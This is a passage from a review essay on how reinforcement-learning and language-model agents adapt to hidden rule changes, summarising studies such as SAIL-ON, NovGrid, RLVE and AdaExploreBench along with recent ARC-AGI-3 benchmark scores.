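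Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, decided against training a large network in advance because they didn't know what changes to prepare for. Their agent instead looks one move ahead and scores the result with a formula whose inputs include rents, the odds of each dice roll and the size of each property set. It updates these values as it plays, so when a rent goes up, the score changes without retraining.

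Before any change, the agent won 76% of its games against three standard opponents, compared with 64% for the next best team. The table shows how it did with hidden changes that the evaluators had rated easy, medium or hard:

| Hidden change | Games won: easy, medium, hard | Trials with correct detection: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object or action | 71%, 65%, 29% | 40%, 47%, 48% |
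| Different values, such as rents or mortgage rates | 70%, 94%, 62% | 90%, 90%, 75% |
| Rearranged properties or color sets | 75%, 78%, 82% | 52%, 32%, 32% |

The agent won more games than usual after the hard rearrangements, although it correctly reported the change in only a third of those trials. It did worst with hard changes that added new kinds of object or action, the only category in which another team did better (43%). The evaluators kept the individual changes secret, so the designers couldn't identify the cause. But a formula can only use the quantities its designers put into it, so a new kind of property or action may have no effect on the score.

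This agent was prepared for change without training on variants. Its designers anticipated that rents might change and made rent an input, much as KataGo's developers did with komi. So although their list of inputs covers every possible rent, it can still miss changes they didn't anticipate, as a list of training variants can.

Holder and colleagues report that, across the program, performing well after a change didn't depend directly on detecting it accurately, and being able to describe a change didn't help agents much in adapting to it. Some agents that couldn't adapt at all were still resilient because their approach didn't depend on the details that had changed. These results support robustness as a partial defense, but they don't show that varied training made the agents robust.

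The program also tested systems that only interpret data. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) describes one that recognizes what people are doing at home from sensor readings. In the hidden rule change it faced, a drop in temperature could set off the motion sensors. Changes that were harder to adapt to tended to be easier to detect, because they made performance fall more sharply.

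SAIL-ON required agents to adapt quickly and on their own. *Introduction to open-world AI* contrasts this with the approach of self-driving car makers, who collect data from many cars, retrain the software, and release a new version. This can add a missing rule to the training data, but only after some cars have encountered it.

### How long it takes to learn a new rule

In SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests, an agent could read many of the altered values from the game. NovGrid's changes are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by acting. In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with PPO for 500,000 steps on a small board where one of two keys opened the door. When they switched which key worked, the agent's average reward fell to about 0.05. It needed about 300,000 more steps to settle at 0.8, still below its earlier level.

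*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) compares PPO and DreamerV2 with WorldCloner, an agent that keeps a list of explicit rules about what each action does. WorldCloner normally leaves its policy alone. If the same rule fails twice in a row, it corrects the list and resumes training, with 40% of its practice in imagined episodes that follow the corrected rules. The table shows how many real steps each agent needed to recover, averaged over three runs:

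| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner can detect that the key has changed after only two failed attempts at the door, but it then takes almost a million steps to find the blue key and update its policy. Prior practice with both keys would help most after detection.

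DreamerV2 never found the shortcut across the harmless lava, even after 2.5 million steps. Its old route still reached the goal, so it stayed away from the lava, and its world model kept predicting that lava was deadly. PPO and WorldCloner found the shortcut because their behavior still varied a little. An agent can't learn from a change it never encounters, so adaptation through trial and error depends more on the type of change than Balloch suggests.

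Balloch later tested eleven learning methods that differed mainly in how they explored. Their average recovery times ranged from 0.97 to 1.58 million steps after the key change, and from 0.9 to 7.6 million after lava became deadly. These averages exclude runs in which the agent did not recover, so they understate the difficulty. Adding noise to the network's weights gave the fastest recovery from the key change but worked poorly for finding the newly safe lava. Methods that encouraged varied experience were more dependable across the changes.

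The results in *NovelGym* (2024) follow the same pattern. All of its agents had perfect scores before the changes, and all their scores dropped sharply after every change except one, a helpful chest that didn't interfere with the task. One agent adapted only when an action failed, so the chest would not trigger adaptation.

### The missing comparison

None of these accounts describes testing an agent trained on many variants of the rules. The NovGrid agents each learned one version of their world before it changed, and SAIL-ON's baseline trained only on the unchanged domain. Balloch and colleagues mention that an agent trained on randomized grids might lose little when the goal moves, but they didn't test one. The XLand and AdA agents did train on many variants, but their developers also designed the tests. The slow recoveries in NovGrid therefore show what happens without preparation, but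 not how much preparation would help.

A direct test would borrow SAIL-ON's firewall. One team would train an agent with memory on 20 varying rules, and another would secretly choose a 21st rule and change it partway through an episode. With the network's weights frozen, the result would help to separate wide coverage from learned inference:

| Behavior after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
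| Succeeds at once, even with its memory cleared | Its usual behavior already works under the new rule |
| Fails, tries other actions, then keeps succeeding, but only if it keeps its memory | It inferred what works under the new rule |
| Keeps failing | Neither its usual behavior nor its habits of testing extend to the new rule |

Two more agents would make the result easier to interpret. One would train for just as long with all the rules fixed, to show whether varying the rules helped. The other would train with the 21st rule varied too, to show how fast an agent can recover when its designers have listed the change. The teams would also have to repeat the test with many hidden rules, since any single one might happen to suit behavior the agent had already learned.

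The number of varied rules also matters. If agents trained with 5, 10 and 20 varying rules recovered progressively faster from changes to rules that had stayed fixed during training, that would be strong evidence that variety teaches a general skill. If only the agent that had practiced with variations of the changed rule recovered quickly, designers would still have to list the right rule in advance.

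## Does the same hold for language-model agents?

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. They can write programs to generate the tasks for this second stage, as researchers do for mazes. The model is the policy, each task is a variant, and the text or command the model writes is its action. The model can also take everything written so far as input, which gives an agent built on it a memory.

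### Puzzles that check their own answers

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) defines a task family, or "verifiable environment", as three parts: a text template, a program that fills it with random problems, and a program that checks the answer. For sorting, the first program draws a list of numbers and the second compares the model's answer with the sorted list. For Sudoku, the first program erases numbers from a completed grid and the second checks that the answer follows the rules. Because the checker doesn't have to solve the puzzle, developers can train a model on problems they have no fast way to solve.

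*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 100 such generators, covering algebra, logic, graphs, games and other fields. Some settings control difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph. Others change a problem's structure or only its presentation, for example by renaming variables, much as domain randomization varies wall colors.

RLVE has 400 hand-written environments and adjusts the difficulty of each one separately. Training starts at level 0. Once the model correctly answers 90% of problems at the hardest current level, RLVE adds a harder level, and it drops the easiest level when the range gets too wide. This resembles how OpenAI automatically widened the randomization for its robot hand, except that RLVE never makes the tasks easier again.

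When Zeng and colleagues trained a model to sort lists at difficulty levels 0 and 1 only, it soon solved every problem and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, few problems were usefully difficult. In joint training on 256 environments, the hardest level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across environments, so no single range would have suited them all. A fixed range of 0 to 20 did worse than an adaptive range for all four models tested.

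### New problems and new kinds of problem

Results on new instances of a familiar task, such as a new list to sort, should be reported separately from results on kinds of puzzles that never appeared in reinforcement learning, because such a puzzle is more like a different game than a new level of a familiar one.

On 4,000 new sorting and multiplication problems, models trained with adaptive difficulty did about as well as, or better than, models trained on the test's own range of difficulty. For the harder test, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. All four models solved more problems from the unseen environments when trained on more environments. Since a single environment can produce unlimited problems, this improvement came from new kinds of problem.

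Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category:

| Category | Correct before training | Correct after training on related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| Algorithms | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% |
| Games | 0% | 3.3% |

Each test had only 50 problems, so the gain in cognition amounts to about one problem. Some gains across categories were much larger. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy from 24% to 53% in algebra and from 1% to 23% in geometry. Part of these gains may come from learning to present answers in the required format, which training also rewarded. But training on either algebra or games lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of visual puzzles presented as text, from 6.5% to about 4%.

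Training transferred to established benchmarks, but unevenly. Training on generated mathematics raised one small model's score on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 percentage points and another's by only 1.1. Training in RLVE's 400 environments raised a model's average over six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing that model's original training raised it by only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much compute.

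### More families, and families that work

Writing hundreds of environments by hand is slow, so later projects look for faster ways to create variety. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) combines existing environments into longer tasks. Training on combinations of 50 environments worked about as well as training on 300 separate ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares 20,000 generated problems from four environments with 25,000 real programming problems. Training on the generated problems led to better results on mathematics, a subject neither set covered.

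Other successors extend the range of tasks. *TRON* (2026) provides 520 environments that generate images for the model to reason about. *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses a broad collection of generators mainly to produce worked examples for the model to imitate, but its answer checkers can also supply rewards.

Language models can write whole environments too, but many of these don't work. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in simulated websites written by a language model could be completed. Three rounds of automatic repair raised this to 90.7%, and agents trained on the repaired sites did better on unseen sites. An agent that fails because a button is broken gets the same low reward as one that makes a mistake, so broken tasks make it harder to learn from failure.

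Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, generate research problems. Each asks an agent to redesign parts of a learning method, using some datasets for development, and then tests the result on others. With m parts that may be open to change and d datasets, there are

(2^m − 1) · (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

combinations, before counting other settings. The first factor counts the ways to open at least one part. The second assigns each dataset to development, testing or neither, with at least one in each of the first two groups. Six parts and four datasets give 63 × 50 = 3,150 tasks. When the researchers tuned an agent's instructions on more of these tasks, it did better both on tasks of the same kinds and in fields of machine learning that they had left out of the tuning.

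### What had the model already read?

Zeng and colleagues kept 50 environments out of reinforcement learning, but the models may already have been familiar with them. RLVE includes Sudoku, sorting and famous computer science problems, and a model has probably seen explanations of all of these. Goldie and colleagues warn that agents can do well on fixed benchmarks by reproducing solutions from their pre-training text. Generating fresh problems makes it unlikely that a model has seen a particular answer, but the model may still have encountered the method.

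Engineers can check whether a robot's new load exceeds its training range, whether a feature ever varied in training, or whether a cue's meaning has changed. Nobody can do this for all of a large language model's training text, so a test that appears to require extrapolation may require only interpolation.

Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning still show that it helped, because the pre-training text was the same in both cases. But we can't tell from them whether it taught a new skill or made the model use an old one more often. The difference matters for adaptation. An agent might try another tool after a failure because it practiced doing so on varied tasks, or because its pre-training text contained many examples of people doing so.

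### A world in which the researchers wrote every word

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* by writing the entire pre-training corpus themselves. It consisted of 9 million short text games in a language of 108 words. They trained their main model, which has 10.7 million parameters, on each game once.

In every game, one to three obstacles block the exit from a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. A locked chest might come with a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, only the hammer works. A failed attempt always produces the word "nothing", so the player can't tell from the message whether the key failed by chance or no longer works.

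If the lock has changed in a share ν of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures with the key is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2^k)

For ν = 5%, this gives 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last attempt, the player wins with probability π using the hammer and 0.8 × (1 − π) using the key, so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. The best player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

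This is close to the earlier calculation with the yellow and blue keys, but here the lock is either changed or normal for the whole game. The model has to infer which kind of world it is in, but it doesn't have to notice a change partway through.

The researchers controlled three features of the corpus:

| Feature | Settings | Effect on switching after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: how many games contain a rule | 900, 9,000 or 90,000 | Rules that were rare in the corpus caught up |
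| Reliability: how often the rule is changed | For example, in 5% or 30% of games | Determined how many failures it took before the model switched |
| Rarity: how often players switch after two failures | From 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000 | Determined whether the model learned to switch at all |

They set the third feature by mixing games from two players. One switched with probability π(k), and the other kept using the default tool until it had failed four times. They varied rarity only for rules that were common and reliable, so they didn't test every combination of the three features.

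When the first player had played every game, the model's choices before reinforcement learning closely matched π(k). For a rule that changed in 5% of games, it gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning lowered the first figure to 10% and raised the second to 77%. For a rule that changed in 30% of games, it raised the probability of switching after one failure from 67% to 84%. Each of these shifts was toward the better choice, even though the familiar tool earned most of the rewards.

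This stopped working when switches were rare in the corpus. When 1 in 23 decisions was a switch, 21 of 30 training runs learned to switch. When about 1 in 115 was, 10 of 30 runs learned to. At 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and training reduced the small probability the model had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half.

### Counting the successes in advance

The reason is the learning method, GRPO, which developers often use for language models. The model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one of four attempts earns 1 point and the rest earn nothing, the successful attempt is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below, so the actions in the successful attempt become more likely. If all four fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. The model can therefore learn to switch from a group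 only if at least one attempt in it switches and succeeds.

Before training, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated how many such groups to expect in a run. The chance of learning to switch was 10% with 10 expected groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80.

The number of attempts is a poor guide. A standard run had 102,400 attempts. If the lock had changed in 5% of problems, and 1% of the attempts on those problems switched in time and won, the run would include only about 51 such wins.

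| Attempts per group | Groups | Groups with a changed lock | Expected groups with a winning switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 50 |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | 18 |

With groups of 256, most of the 20 useful groups contain a winning switch, but there are too few of these groups. In the experiment with the most frequent switches, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. When the same 400 problems were shown eight times, all 10 runs with groups of 256 learned to switch, because each repetition is another chance for a group to contain a winning switch.

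More training also helped where switches had seemed too rare to learn. When switches occurred at a rate of 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with between four and eight times as much training, almost exactly the number predicted. For switches ten times rarer, the researchers estimate that a run would need about 40 times the standard amount of training to have an even chance of success. They also repeated seven of the tests with twelve changes to the training method and model size. These changes sometimes affected how many successful groups a run needed, but the number of groups remained a better predictor than the number of attempts or the number of different problems.

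In the 210 runs that varied rarity, the model usually learned to switch for all nine tested rules (53 runs) or for none (138). In one run, it never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit of trying the other tool. This supports the idea that practice with some rules can prepare an agent for others, although all the rules had the same form and the model had seen each of them in its corpus.

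The largest of these models had 85 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, an openly available language model trained on ordinary text. After one failure, it switched 95% of the time when its initial preference for the usual tool was weak and 74% when that preference was strong. It couldn't play whole games reliably enough for reinforcement learning, so nobody yet knows whether the same count predicts learning in a model like it.

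### Rules that change without warning

In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a hidden rule changes partway through a task. For example, an agent might schedule factory orders by choosing among four actions, ranging from leaving the schedule alone to moving work to another line. Each order comes with eight numbers, such as the hours of labor remaining, but only three of them matter. The agent has to find out which three, and whether a higher value of each calls for stronger or weaker action.

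An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may run up to 16 probes, which are cases it makes up to see how well every action would do in them. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the program replaces one of the three relevant numbers with another and reverses the effect of a second. It doesn't announce the change, so the agent can discover it only through new probes or falling scores. The agent can't look back at past test cases, but it can still see its own probes and past scores.

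Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, scoring 67.3 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100. Wang and colleagues tested the seven other models under three more conditions. In one, the rule never changed; in another, past test cases stayed visible; and in the third, the agent had to probe before every batch.

| Model | Standard test | No rule change | Past cases visible | Forced probing |
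|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 32.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 36.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 28.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 |

Removing the rule change raised scores by 6.2 points on average in the main comparison of six models, or 5.3 points when Qwen3.5-9B is included. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained the most, 14.7 points. The weakest models gained almost nothing because they had barely learned the first rule.

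GPT-6-Sol gained only 0.6 points from a stable rule, but the rule change did affect it. The six strongest models' scores fell by an average of 27 points in the first batch after the change, and over the last two batches each was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level. GPT-6-Sol may have gained so little from a stable rule because it also investigated less, with 57 different probes per episode instead of 99.

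Gathering evidence was a separate difficulty. In the same six-model comparison, keeping past cases visible raised scores by an average of 9.4 points, even though the rule still changed, but forcing agents to probe more lowered the average by 2 points. GPT-6-Luna made three times as many different probes and scored slightly worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can learn from good evidence but often choose uninformative experiments. Extra evidence can also mislead models, as with Qwen3.8-27B, which did worse with past cases visible. It made far fewer probes and almost never repeated an old one to check whether its result still held.

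Models were also better at noticing when a different number had started to matter (they identified 33.5% of these changes) than when a familiar number's effect had reversed (10.8%). In one episode, GPT-6-Sol compared two cases that differed only in whether a production line was speeding up or slowing down. The results showed that the effect had reversed, but GPT-6-Sol still reported the old direction at the end of the episode.

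Wang and colleagues provide 1,000 further episodes for training, but they tested the models without training them on these episodes. The scores therefore show that broadly trained models have trouble with hidden changes, but they don't measure how much training on such changes would help.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar game. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on finishing levels and on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

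At its release, the leading models all scored below 1%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% in July, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September. These are some of the newest scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, which run to November 20, 2026:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-3 score |
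|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 97.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 72.44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | 35.00% |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21 | 10.05% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | October 17 | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | 2.82% |

The best models now learn new games efficiently by experimenting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan.

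Memory made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also came from a setup that did both. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

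An agent that runs on a single graphics card can also do well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built one on an open model. The agent uses short series of actions to test ideas about a game, and it saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices combined, not to the files or any other single part.

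These results are strong evidence that language-model agents can adapt to new rules with fixed weights. They don't show where the ability comes from, since a model may have learned to explore from ordinary text, from reinforcement learning on generated games, or from both.

Success on ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't guarantee success when a known rule changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than GPT-6-Sol on AdaExploreBench despite its 35% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came third there with a single-figure score on ARC-AGI-3. The setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the ARC-AGI-3 games are also easier in one respect because their mechanics are deterministic. If an action that has always worked fails in the same situation, the agent's idea of the rule must be wrong. If a key normally fails one time in five, a single failure doesn't show that.
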